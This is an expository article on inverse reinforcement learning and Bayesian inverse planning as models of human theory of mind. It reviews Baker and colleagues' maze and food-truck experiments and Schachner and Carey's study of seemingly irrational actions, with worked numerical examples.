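# Inverse reinforcement learning as a model of theory of mind: its main successes and what remains hard

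## What theory of mind and inverse reinforcement learning are

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain and predict what that person does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine learning problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour, and the term also covers the methods for solving that problem. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it, with negative numbers for what the agent would rather avoid. Psychologists have studied theory of mind since the late 1970s, for much of that time without mathematical models. Computer scientists took up IRL around 2000, partly so that machines could learn from experts. Both theory of mind and IRL involve inferring the hidden causes of visible behaviour, and since the mid-2000s cognitive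 scientists have used the mathematics of IRL to model how people infer one another's mental states.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which someone opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns round. From these movements alone, most onlookers would say that the person was looking for something, thought it might be in the room, and saw that it was not. They would probably also expect the person to try somewhere else next.

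The classic test of theory of mind in children uses a false belief. In the best-known version, a doll named Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Three-year-olds usually say the box, and most children get it right by about five. Sally's belief has to be false because a child could otherwise answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about Sally's mind. Only older children pass language-dependent tests like this one, but Baker and colleagues point out that a simpler capacity, tied to watching others move and reach for things, appears in some form in infancy. Most IRL models of theory of mind are meant to capture that simpler capacity.

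### A mathematical agent

Before anyone can infer what an agent wants, they need some account of how wanting leads to acting. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of five things:

$$(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates these terms with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. $T$ represents the uncertainty about where the ball will land, and every shot has a reward of $-1$.

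A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. To choose well the agent has to look past the immediate reward, so planning algorithms compute a longer-run quantity for each action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

Here $V^*(s')$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from $s'$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is therefore the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. An optimal agent always picks the action with the highest $Q^*$.

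Real agents slip, and modellers mostly allow for this with the softmax choice rule (also known as the Boltzmann rule), under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1. In a model of theory of mind, $\beta$ describes how reliably the observer expects the agent to choose the best action. Baker and colleagues therefore fitted $\beta$ to the judgements of people who watched the agent on screen, rather than to the agent's behaviour.

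An MDP has one serious gap for this purpose: the agent always knows which state it is in. Put Sally in an MDP and she walks straight to the box, which is the three-year-old's answer. The remedy is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O(o \mid s)$ for how probable each observation is in each state. The agent no longer sees the state. It holds a belief $b$, a probability for every state, and revises it after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

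$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The policy now depends on $b$ instead of the true state. Sally has observed nothing that would change her $b$, which still puts nearly all its weight on the basket, so she goes there.

### Running the planner backwards

A planner is an algorithm that takes a reward function and a situation (and, in a POMDP, a belief) and computes the probability of each action. Run forwards, it predicts behaviour. If a woman wants coffee, for example, the planner gives the probability that she turns left. To run it backwards, the observer holds the action fixed and varies the mental state to find which desires and beliefs would have made that action likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compare this with vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, while computer graphics produces an image from a scene. They describe inverse planning as the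 principle of rationality in reverse. That principle, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is the expectation that agents will choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs.

Stuart Russell named the computational problem in 1998. In his formulation, as Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, report it, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour, if necessary also of what its senses take in, and perhaps a model of its surroundings, and must determine the reward the agent is optimising. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem an exact form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Take an MDP with the reward function missing, and a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the missing function. Find an $R$ that explains the policy. If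 reward depends only on the state, $R$ qualifies when, for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) - T(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; 0$$

where $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the discounted reward, measured by $R$, that the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ from $s'$. In words, the action the agent takes must lead to a future at least as good as any other action would. Many reward functions pass (a reward of zero everywhere always does), so Ng and Russell added a preference for one that separates the agent's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They gave algorithms for an observer who knows the whole policy and another for the more realistic observer who has only a finite set of trajectories, the recorded sequences of states and actions.

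They saw two uses for a solution. One was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert. The other, which includes theory of mind, was finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. A method can succeed at the first without succeeding at the second. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert even though it may never recover the expert's reward. That is enough for a machine that only has to perform the task, but an account of theory of mind needs the hidden reward itself.

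Ng and Russell's version also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, and it returns a single answer. Human judgements about other minds come in degrees. The Bayesian form of the problem suits them better:

$$P(\text{mental state} \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{mental state}) \times P(\text{mental state})$$

The last factor is the prior, the observer's probability for each mental state before seeing the agent act. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The factor between them comes from the forward planner. When the observer is a person and the unknown is a goal, desire or belief, cognitive scientists mostly call this Bayesian inverse planning. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) was an early example. It used one model both to infer an agent's goal and to predict what the agent would then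 do in a new situation.

Suppose a woman steps out of her office into the middle of a corridor, with the kitchen three steps to the left and the printer three steps to the right. Getting what she wants is worth 10, each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. If she wants coffee, going left is worth 10 − 3 = 7, while a first step to the right is worth 10 − 5 = 5, because she then has to walk four steps back to the kitchen. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax rule gives her an 88% chance of stepping left if she wants coffee and a 12% chance if she wants the printer.

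Suppose a colleague is watching her. He has just heard her send a document to print, so his prior for coffee is only 20%. When she steps left, Bayes' rule raises it to 65%, and a second step left raises it to 93%. If he thinks she wanders about absent-mindedly ($\beta = 0.1$), the same two steps raise it only to 27%. If she looks into the kitchen and turns back, an MDP can treat that only as a slip or a change of mind. In a POMDP, the colleague can conclude that she believed there was coffee and saw that there was none.

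Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the machine-learning version in 2007. For observed state–action pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, and with $\beta$ in place of their symbol, the posterior is

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)}\, P(R)$$

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. Under these assumptions, the observer needs neither a complete policy nor a faultless expert, and can use prior knowledge. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case. If the policy is optimal and fully specified, that method returns the most probable reward function under a prior in which most states are likely to carry almost no reward. The older method therefore had a prior too, but an unstated one. Ramachandran and Amir's approach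 is computationally demanding because each candidate $R$ needs its own $Q^*$, which means solving a planning problem for every hypothesis about what the agent wants.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), reviewing cognitive science for control engineers, reject the assumption that people are rational as a description of how they decide, citing the many violations psychologists have recorded since the 1970s. But the assumption has done well as a description of how people interpret each other. Ho and Griffiths cite experiments in which adults, children and infants read others' behaviour roughly as the theory predicts, taking account of goals, the cost of actions and what the other person could see. Both findings can be true because a model of theory of mind describes the observer, and observers may expect other people to be more rational than they are. A model can therefore match human judgements closely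 and still be wrong about the person being observed.

### Jara-Ettinger's review

In 2019, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, a co-author of the 2017 paper by Baker and colleagues, connected the two fields in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, an article in *Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences*. Engineers had developed most IRL methods without considering psychology. Jara-Ettinger proposed treating these methods as theories of how people understand one another and asking where they succeed and fall short.

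The successes he listed come from both fields. Engineers had predicted pedestrians' paths and made robots move in ways that let people read the robots' goals. IRL had also helped to explain teaching by action, where a demonstrator acts so as to make a reward clear to observers, and a kind of imitation in which the learner copies the reward rather than the movements. A learner who knows the reward can make a new plan when the surroundings change, unlike one who knows only the movements. The last success was inferring beliefs and desires together from a single course of action. These successes are not equally strong evidence about human minds. A program may predict pedestrians' paths very well in ways no person does, so testing the psychological claim requires comparing the program's inferences with human observers' judgments.

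One of the five challenges Jara-Ettinger named is the amount of computation required, which also concerns machine-learning researchers. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) list among the field's main difficulties that the work of finding a solution grows faster than the size of the problem. Another of Jara-Ettinger's challenges is the need for data. Engineers often have large sets of expert trajectories to learn from, whereas people draw flexible inferences from a single observation, according to *Learning from other minds*, a review of research on social learning. Ho and Griffiths attribute the difference to people's extensive background knowledge, which is why cognitive scientists tend to prefer Bayesian methods with strong priors.

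Two more of his challenges are that these models give too little structure to the beliefs and desires the observer infers. Ruiz-Serra and Harré found that most work on IRL has neglected beliefs altogether. Even a POMDP reduces a belief to a list of probabilities over states that the modeller specified beforehand. For desires, a standard reward function attaches numbers to states, and Ho and Griffiths note that it generally cannot express a desire to do things in a certain order, such as reaching a goal only after completing another task. Researchers have tried richer notations, including temporal logic and small programs, but these make inference even slower.

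The remaining challenge is variation in how people think. The softmax rule uses one number to represent all the ways a person differs from an ideal planner, and it treats every departure as random. But people who plan badly often make consistent errors, and two people with the same desires and beliefs may still decide differently.

Jara-Ettinger noted that researchers disagree on whether a reward function represents a goal, a desire or an intention. In their 2009 paper, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum gave the agent a goal, a rewarding state that ended its penalties once reached. In 2017, Baker and colleagues instead gave each of several places to eat its own reward and treated those rewards as desires. Ruiz-Serra and Harré also read rewards as desires, but they locate intentions in the policy. The choice affects what an experiment can show, because where a man is going can differ from where he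 would most like to go, for example when his favourite restaurant is closed.

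## Guessing an agent's destination in a maze

An agent stands partway along a straight corridor, with goal A at one end and goal B at the other. Each step costs 1 until the agent arrives, and an observer begins with equal priors on A and B. As in the office corridor, a step the wrong way adds 2 to the total cost, because the agent has to undo it. A step towards A is therefore $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely if the agent wants A as it is if the agent wants B, and each further step multiplies the odds again:

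$$\frac{P(A \mid n \text{ steps towards } A)}{P(B \mid n \text{ steps towards } A)} = e^{2\beta n}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the probability of A is 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. An observer who expects a more careless agent, with $\beta = 0.25$, needs four steps to reach 0.88. These probabilities don't depend on the distance to either goal.

If the agent takes three steps towards A and then two back towards B, the formula again gives 0.88 for A, because it counts only the net movement of one step towards A. Most people would probably disagree and say that the agent had changed its mind, or that it had gone up the corridor to do something and was now heading to B. In 2009, Baker and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which kinds of goal people infer when they watch someone move, and whether a planning model predicts their judgements better than a simple rule of thumb.

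### Four models of the observer

Baker and colleagues' paper opens with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She might be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. The researchers turned each explanation into a different prior over goals and combined each prior with the same softmax planner.

The fixed-goal model, M1, assumes that the agent pursues a single destination until it gets there. It treats every detour as noise, so it can fit an erratic path only with a low $\beta$. The changing-goals model, M2, adds a probability $\gamma$ that the agent's goal changes after any action. The subgoals model, M3, keeps the final destination constant but adds, with probability $\kappa$, a place that the agent has to visit first. The three models are compared with a heuristic, H, which uses only the last move and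 assumes that the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier conference paper on two of the three experiments, wrote out the calculation for changing goals. If $s_t$ is the agent's position at time $t$ and $g_t$ its goal, the observer updates after each move by

$$P(g_t \mid s_{1:t+1}) \;\propto\; P(s_{t+1} \mid g_t, s_t) \sum_{g_{t-1}} P(g_t \mid g_{t-1})\, P(g_{t-1} \mid s_{1:t})$$

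The planner supplies the first factor, the probability of the latest move given a goal. The sum carries forward the observer's belief from before that move, weakened by the chance that the agent has since switched goals. If the observer in the corridor allows a 10% chance of a switch between steps, with $\beta = 1$, the probability of A is 0.98 after three steps towards A. It falls to 0.51 after one step back and to 0.12 after a second. After the first step back, the fixed-goal model still gives 0.98, while H drops to 0.12.

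### Ratings in the middle of a journey

In Experiment 1, sixteen people from MIT's volunteer pool watched animations of a small circle moving through a room, seen from above. The room was a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, and a third goal, C, appeared in one of four places. A wall extended from the bottom edge and was either solid or had a gap the circle could pass through. The cover story was that scientists had filmed intelligent aliens, each heading for a different goal.

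Each of the 99 animations stopped before the alien reached its goal. Participants picked the most likely goal and then rated the others against it on a nine-point scale, from equally likely to extremely unlikely. They saw the shortest animations first, so that they never saw how a journey continued before judging its beginning. In the models, the alien could step in any of eight directions or stay put. The penalty was 1 for a straight step or for staying put and $\sqrt{2}$ for a diagonal step, so a rational alien would take the shortest route.

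Two animations with the same path and goals give the clearest evidence that people consider the possible routes. In both, the alien went round the wall and then turned down towards B. Early in the journey, participants gave A and B similar probabilities if the wall was solid, but rated B significantly lower if it had a gap, presumably because an alien bound for B would have cut through. A rule based only on the direction of travel would give the same answer for both mazes.

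Baker and colleagues then measured how closely each model's probabilities followed the average human ratings, using a correlation in which 1 would be perfect agreement. They cross-validated the scores, a procedure that keeps a model from winning merely because it has more parameters to adjust. The results for all three experiments were:

| Model | Exp. 1: goal judged mid-path | Exp. 2: earlier goal judged in retrospect | Exp. 3: later route predicted |
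|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, the changing-goals model performed best, but it beat the heuristic by only 0.01. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but a critic could fairly question whether it justified the model's added complexity. On most trials the agent was clearly heading for one place, and all four models made similar predictions.

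Baker and colleagues' reply rests on trials where the last move and the whole path suggest different goals. In these trials, the alien goes round a wall with a gap in it. At the tenth step, its latest moves fit A and B equally well, but the earlier detour favours A. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas H gave the two goals almost equal probability. Participants stayed with A if the eleventh step was also ambiguous, and switched to B if it led clearly towards B. The changing-goals model reproduced the whole pattern. H missed the preference for A, M1 still favoured A after the turn towards B, and M3 switched only weakly. All of H's large errors, and most of M1's and M3's, came at the tenth and eleventh steps in mazes with a gap.

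This answers the memory part of the objection, since people do use the earlier part of the path. It is less informative about planning, because H also relies on the planner. Baker and colleagues built H by setting $\gamma$ to 1 in the changing-goals model, so that knowing the agent's goal at one step doesn't help the observer predict its goal at the next. H therefore ignores the past, but it still uses the planner, walls included, to work out which goal the last move served. Its score of 0.96 is no evidence that people manage without planning. The comparison between the solid wall and the wall with a gap is a more direct test of that.

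### Looking back and predicting ahead

Experiment 2 used the same paths with 16 new participants. They first saw the longest version of each path, then a red cross marked an earlier point, and they rated which goal the alien had in mind when it was there. M1 and M3 assume that the agent's final goal never changes, so they give the same answer for every point on a path. The changing-goals model combines the moves before and after the marked point, and its answer can vary from point to point. In the corridor, given all five steps and a 10% chance of switching, it puts the probability that the goal was A at 0.97 for the second step and 0.12 for the fifth. M1 puts it at 0.88 for both.

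Participants' answers did vary along the path, which is why M1 and M3 fell below 0.6 while the changing-goals model reached 0.95 and H 0.91. M3 did less badly in the 2007 report, where Baker and colleagues gave a subgoal model a correlation of 0.78 on the retrospective task, but the changing-goals model still performed much better. They also found that ratings made in retrospect correlated at 0.89 with another group's ratings at the same points mid-journey, so knowing how the path ended changed people's judgements, though not drastically.

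The wording of the task may have helped M2. Asking for an alien's goal at a particular moment hints that the goal might change, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have biased people towards changes of goal. In line with this, the best-fitting settings for the changing-goals model shifted from $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.25$ in Experiment 1, which describe a fairly reliable agent that seldom switches goals, to $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.65$ in Experiment 2, which describe a much noisier and more changeable one. Participants in Experiment 2 had read that the scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which might explain some of the shift, and the task was probably harder. The researchers had to estimate the observer's assumptions afresh for each experiment, although a broad range of values around the best settings gave nearly the same correlations.

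Experiment 3 examined subgoals, developing an idea from the 2005 study. In that study, Baker and colleagues showed 16 observers a mouse running to a piece of cheese from four starting places. Observers knew that the mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path. In one condition it did so, and in the other it always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After each run, observers rated which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place. The first run was the same in both conditions, and everyone then leaned towards the direct route. With each further run via the unmarked spot, observers grew more confident that the mouse would go that way again.

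The logic is a Bayesian form of Occam's razor. Some list of subgoals can fit any path perfectly, so a good fit alone is poor evidence for a subgoal. Because a subgoal could be in many places, each place has a low prior. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a subgoal, which is equally likely to be any of 100 squares, and sees the agent take two extra steps to pass through one of them. With $\beta = 1$, this detour is roughly $e^2$, or 7.4, times as probable if that square is a subgoal than if the agent has none. Comparing only those two explanations, the observer should give the subgoal a probability of about 7% after one such journey, 35% after two and 80% after three. If the detour were longer, the observer would need fewer journeys to reach the same confidence.

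Baker and colleagues tested both effects with 23 participants in 2009. Each participant saw up to four example journeys by one alien to a marked goal. After each journey, they rated two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through the suspected subgoal. The researchers varied whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall in the way, and how far out of the alien's way the suspected subgoal lay. Participants inferred a subgoal when the alien repeatedly took an indirect path through the same square, and more strongly when the detour was long. They did not infer one when the alien's path bent to avoid a wall.

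Here M3's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. M1 always predicted the direct route, and its predictions were unrelated to the ratings (−0.03). M2 and H, which the researchers had to extend before they could predict new journeys, reached 0.54. They treated each detour as a change of mind, so they did not strongly predict the same detour on the next journey.

People thus seemed to think in terms of changing goals in two experiments and subgoals in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers choose the kind of goal, as well as the goal itself, from what they see. To check whether this was reasonable, they calculated how probable the animations were under each model, without using the human ratings. In every experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' movements also best matched people's ratings. In Experiment 1, the log probability was −641.9 for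 changing goals and −651.6 for subgoals. In Experiment 3, subgoals did better (−236.5, against −294.3 for changing goals). H predicted people's ratings in Experiment 1 almost as well as the changing-goals model, but it explained the aliens' movements there worst of all (−778.5). The analysis makes the switch between models look less arbitrary, but the researchers proposed this explanation to solve a puzzle in their existing data and did not test it on new participants.

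### How far the maze results reach

The experiments made guessing goals easier than it is in ordinary life, where an observer has to come up with the candidate goals before weighing them. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers marked the three possible goals with letters. They told participants in advance that the moving circle was an intelligent being. The circle had full knowledge of the maze, so participants didn't have to work out what it believed. Experiment 3 was more open because a subgoal could be any square, but the setting was still a small grid with a visible final goal.

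Inferring goals also becomes harder when an agent can have many at once. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved that finding the most probable explanation is tractable for M1, M2 and M3, meaning that the computation grows manageably with the length of the path. The problem becomes NP-hard if an agent may pursue any number of goals simultaneously, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems. They proved this by translating a standard logic puzzle into a question about goals. Each goal stands for a statement that may be true or false, and each observed action stands for a condition that some of those statements must satisfy. An efficient method for finding the goals behind the actions would therefore also solve the puzzle efficiently.

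Watching for a shorter time does not remove the difficulty, because even a single action can pose the whole inference problem. Blokpoel and colleagues found that the difficulty disappears if the agent has only a few goals or if one explanation is far more probable than the rest. The mazes in the 2009 study were designed to meet the first condition. Everyday behaviour may often meet one or the other, but the goals of someone who is hurrying to work, avoiding a neighbour and looking for a café all at once are harder to infer than those of any agent in that study.

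The data are also averages over few people, 16 in each of the first two experiments and 23 in the third, all volunteers from one university. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings and averaged them before comparing them with a model, so a correlation of 0.97 describes the average observer. When the group rates A nearly twice as likely as B, every participant may hold that graded opinion, or some may be sure of A while others ignore the early part of the path and think A and B equally likely. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the averages, and only the first would show that individuals weigh evidence as the model does.

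Even if the model fit every individual perfectly, it would leave open how people arrive at their answers. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether we understand others through a theory of how minds work or by simulating them, using our own decision-making as a stand-in for theirs. Baker and colleagues started from the theory view but accept that inverse planning is compatible with both. The planner that the observer runs backwards could be general knowledge about agents or the observer's own planner. Baker and colleagues proposed measuring how people themselves plan in a maze, then testing whether inverting those plans predicts how the same people interpret others. If it did, that would favour simulation.

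### When the movement is the goal

All four models assume that the agent is trying to get somewhere, which isn't a dancer's main aim in crossing a stage. In their 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues had already noted a hint of this problem in a study of infants by György Gergely and colleagues, in which an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. Most infants later copied the odd method if the adult's hands had been free, but few did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, which gave her a reason not to use her hands. The infants seemed to treat an unnecessary method as part of what she wanted. The 2005 model handled such cases by adding a location that the agent had to pass through, but this can only describe a route, so it doesn't work for a dance.

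Schachner and Carey's *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions* (2013) tested whether adults ever conclude that someone moves just in order to move. Participants watched an animated character called Tim repeatedly jump, slide to one side and back, jump again, and slide to the other side and back. Some participants also saw coloured balls and boxes, and the same movements sorted the balls by colour. All 26 of them said that Tim was sorting balls. Of the 102 who saw no balls or boxes, 50 said that his intention was to make the movements.

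People's answers about Tim's intention were also related to what they expected next. Of those who said the movements themselves were his goal, 36 of 43 expected the left–right pattern to continue. Among people who had watched the same empty scene but thought he was after something outside himself, 15 of 26 expected it to continue, which is no better than chance. It is therefore unlikely that people described the movements only because they had no better answer. A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 participants said that he intended the movements, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself.

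The third experiment separated the effect of inefficiency from the effects of repetition and amount of movement. When Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it, none of 30 people named the movement as his goal. When he hopped towards the box and then away again, 10 of 30 did. With further rounds of hopping back and forth, the counts were 12, 13 and 10 of 30, with no significant differences between them. So the amount of movement and repetition mattered little once the path was no longer a sensible way to reach the box.

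Schachner and Carey explain this with the same Bayesian reasoning that governs subgoals. Any movement could be someone's goal, so there are very many such goals and each has a tiny prior. An observer should infer one only when an action is clearly intentional and no external goal explains it. Even then, many people prefer to imagine an external goal. Of the 102 people who saw Tim in an empty scene, 33 gave him a goal that nothing on the screen suggested and no list of marked goals would have included, such as looking for something or reaching for an object overhead.

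The maze models cannot represent Tim's dance because the order of the moves matters, and a reward attached to squares cannot express order. M1 would treat the dance as noise, and M2 would treat it as repeated changes of goal. M3 could at best identify a place he passes through. Schachner and Carey made their Bayesian argument in words and did not fit a model. To reproduce their results, an inverse-planning program would need hypotheses that reward whole sequences of moves, with priors low enough that it would still infer Tim was sorting balls whenever there were balls to sort.

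## Food trucks: inferring what someone wants, believes and has seen

A student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, serve a campus with only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. A spot may also be empty. From his door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

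In their 2017 study, Baker and colleagues showed this walk to 16 people as a simple animation. On average, the participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had set off believing the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. None of the models from the 2009 maze study could give that answer. They assumed that the agent knew where everything was and that its final goal was one of the places marked on the screen, but the Mexican truck was nowhere on campus.

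Made-up numbers help explain how such a short walk can reveal so much. Suppose the student's favourite food is worth 20 to him, his second choice 10 and his last choice 0, and each step subtracts 1. The Korean truck is 2 steps from his door. The far spot comes into view at a corner 6 steps from the door. From that corner, the far spot is 2 steps further on and the Korean truck is 4 steps back. The far spot could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, and the student gives the possibility he expects a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. Six possible rankings of the trucks and three possible expectations make 18 combinations of desire and belief.

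If Korean is his favourite, he should go straight there whatever he expects. If it is his second choice, going straight there is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Going to look is worth 20 − 8 = 12 if his favourite is there and 10 − 10 = 0 if it isn't, so he should look only if he thinks the chance of finding his favourite is above two-thirds. If Korean is his last choice, he should look unless he expects an empty spot. He should therefore walk past the Korean truck in only six of the 18 combinations.

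When he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, only one of the six still fits: he likes Mexican best and Korean second, and he expected the Mexican truck. An observer who starts with all 18 equally likely and uses the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ ends up more than 99% sure of it. If the far spot had been empty, the student would have gone back to the Korean truck in all six cases, and the observer couldn't have told whether he had hoped for Mexican or Lebanese.

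### From sight to belief to action

Baker and colleagues' model observer pictures the student as a POMDP agent. The student sees everything in his line of sight, in all directions, and nothing behind a wall. He uses Bayes' rule to combine what he sees with what he already believed. He then plans, weighing the value of eating at each truck against a small constant cost per step, and chooses his actions by the softmax rule. His beliefs can change along the way, but his desires stay the same throughout the walk. For a single action, the observer's inference is

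$$\Pr(B,D,P,S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1,D) \times \Pr(B_1 \mid P,B_0) \times \Pr(P \mid S) \times \Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

Here $S$ is the situation (where the walls, the trucks and the student are) and $P$ is what the student perceives. $B_0$ is his belief before he looks and $B_1$ is his belief afterwards. $B$ stands for the two together. $D$ is his desires and $A$ is his action.

The last factor is the observer's prior over the student's starting beliefs, his desires and the situation. The other three describe how the student's mind works. $\Pr(P \mid S)$ gives the probability that he sees a particular thing in a particular situation, $\Pr(B_1 \mid P,B_0)$ describes how he revises his belief, and $\Pr(A \mid B_1,D)$ is the planner. For a whole walk, the observer repeats the calculation at each step, using the student's revised belief from one step as his starting belief for the next.

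At the corner, for example, the Lebanese truck comes into view, so $B_1$ now puts all its probability on that truck. The student is then likely to turn back only if he prefers Korean to Lebanese by enough to outweigh the extra walk. His earlier decision to pass the Korean truck depended on what he believed before he reached the corner, so it is the observer's evidence for the false belief.

Because one formula contains all the unknowns, the observer can also fill gaps in their own knowledge. If the observer can't see the far spot either, and the student goes round the building and doesn't come back, the observer can conclude that there is a truck behind the building and that the student likes it better than the Korean one.

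The simulated student goes to look only when looking might get him a better lunch, because the model gives him no separate desire for information. In a variation Baker and colleagues describe, the wall has a window that he can see through but not climb through. If the window is close enough to where he starts, the model sometimes predicts that he will go there first. People might describe this as wanting to find out which truck is on the other side. Baker and colleagues left explicit goals of that kind to future work.

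### Judging desires and beliefs together

Baker and colleagues' first experiment used 78 scenarios that varied the buildings, the trucks on campus, the starting point and the path. They analysed 73, leaving out five in which a rational agent would not have behaved as shown. After each animation, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The animation marked the area the student could see at each step, so participants did not have to work out his line of sight.

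The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief is an MDP, in which the student always knows where the trucks are. NoCost keeps his uncertainty but removes the penalty for walking. The motion heuristic does not model the student's mind. It adds up cues, such as whether he moved towards a truck or an alternative, with weights fitted to people's ratings. The table gives each model's cross-validated correlation with the average ratings, including those from a second experiment about hidden food carts.

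| Model | Desires (Exp. 1) | Beliefs (Exp. 1) | Hidden cart locations (Exp. 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth (TrueBelief) | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free (NoCost) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief was bound to fail on beliefs, since it can never attribute a false one. It also did worse than the full model on desires, because a student who already knew about the Lebanese truck would have had no good reason to go round the building and back. NoCost shows that beliefs are hard to infer without assuming that walking takes effort. If walking takes no effort, the student loses nothing by checking the far spot, so his checking it is weak evidence of what he expected to find there. In both cases, removing one assumption also made the model's judgements about something else worse, as we would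 expect if people infer beliefs and desires together.

The full model also reproduced some finer patterns in people's judgments. When an animation stopped just as the student saw a truck in the far spot and paused, people took the pause as weak evidence that this wasn't the truck he had hoped for, but if the spot was empty, they drew no conclusion about which truck he had wanted. The model made the same distinction without a built-in rule about pauses, because a student who could see his favourite truck would probably have kept walking.

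The heuristic predicts people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model does, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fall mostly into two clusters, which match people's ratings well enough to give a high correlation, but that it predicts hardly any of the differences within each cluster. They add that it did worst of all the models on desires. These replies are reasonable, but the belief ratings alone still don't show that people reason about a mind. The better evidence is that the full model predicts both desire and belief ratings from one set of assumptions about the student, while the heuristic needed five fitted weights for each.

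The result for desires has a different weakness. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within each type. The model predicted the differences between types very well (a correlation of 0.95). But when Baker and colleagues controlled for scenario type, the correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation of 0.91 for desires is therefore closer to evidence from seven successful tests than from 73.

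The model was better at predicting the details of people's belief ratings. Small changes in the layout affected these ratings more than desire ratings, as the model predicted, and its predictions for individual scenarios correlated with belief ratings at 0.28 after the same kind of control. Scenario type remained the stronger predictor, at 0.63, possibly because people notice that the student went out of his way but don't measure the detour as exactly as the model does.

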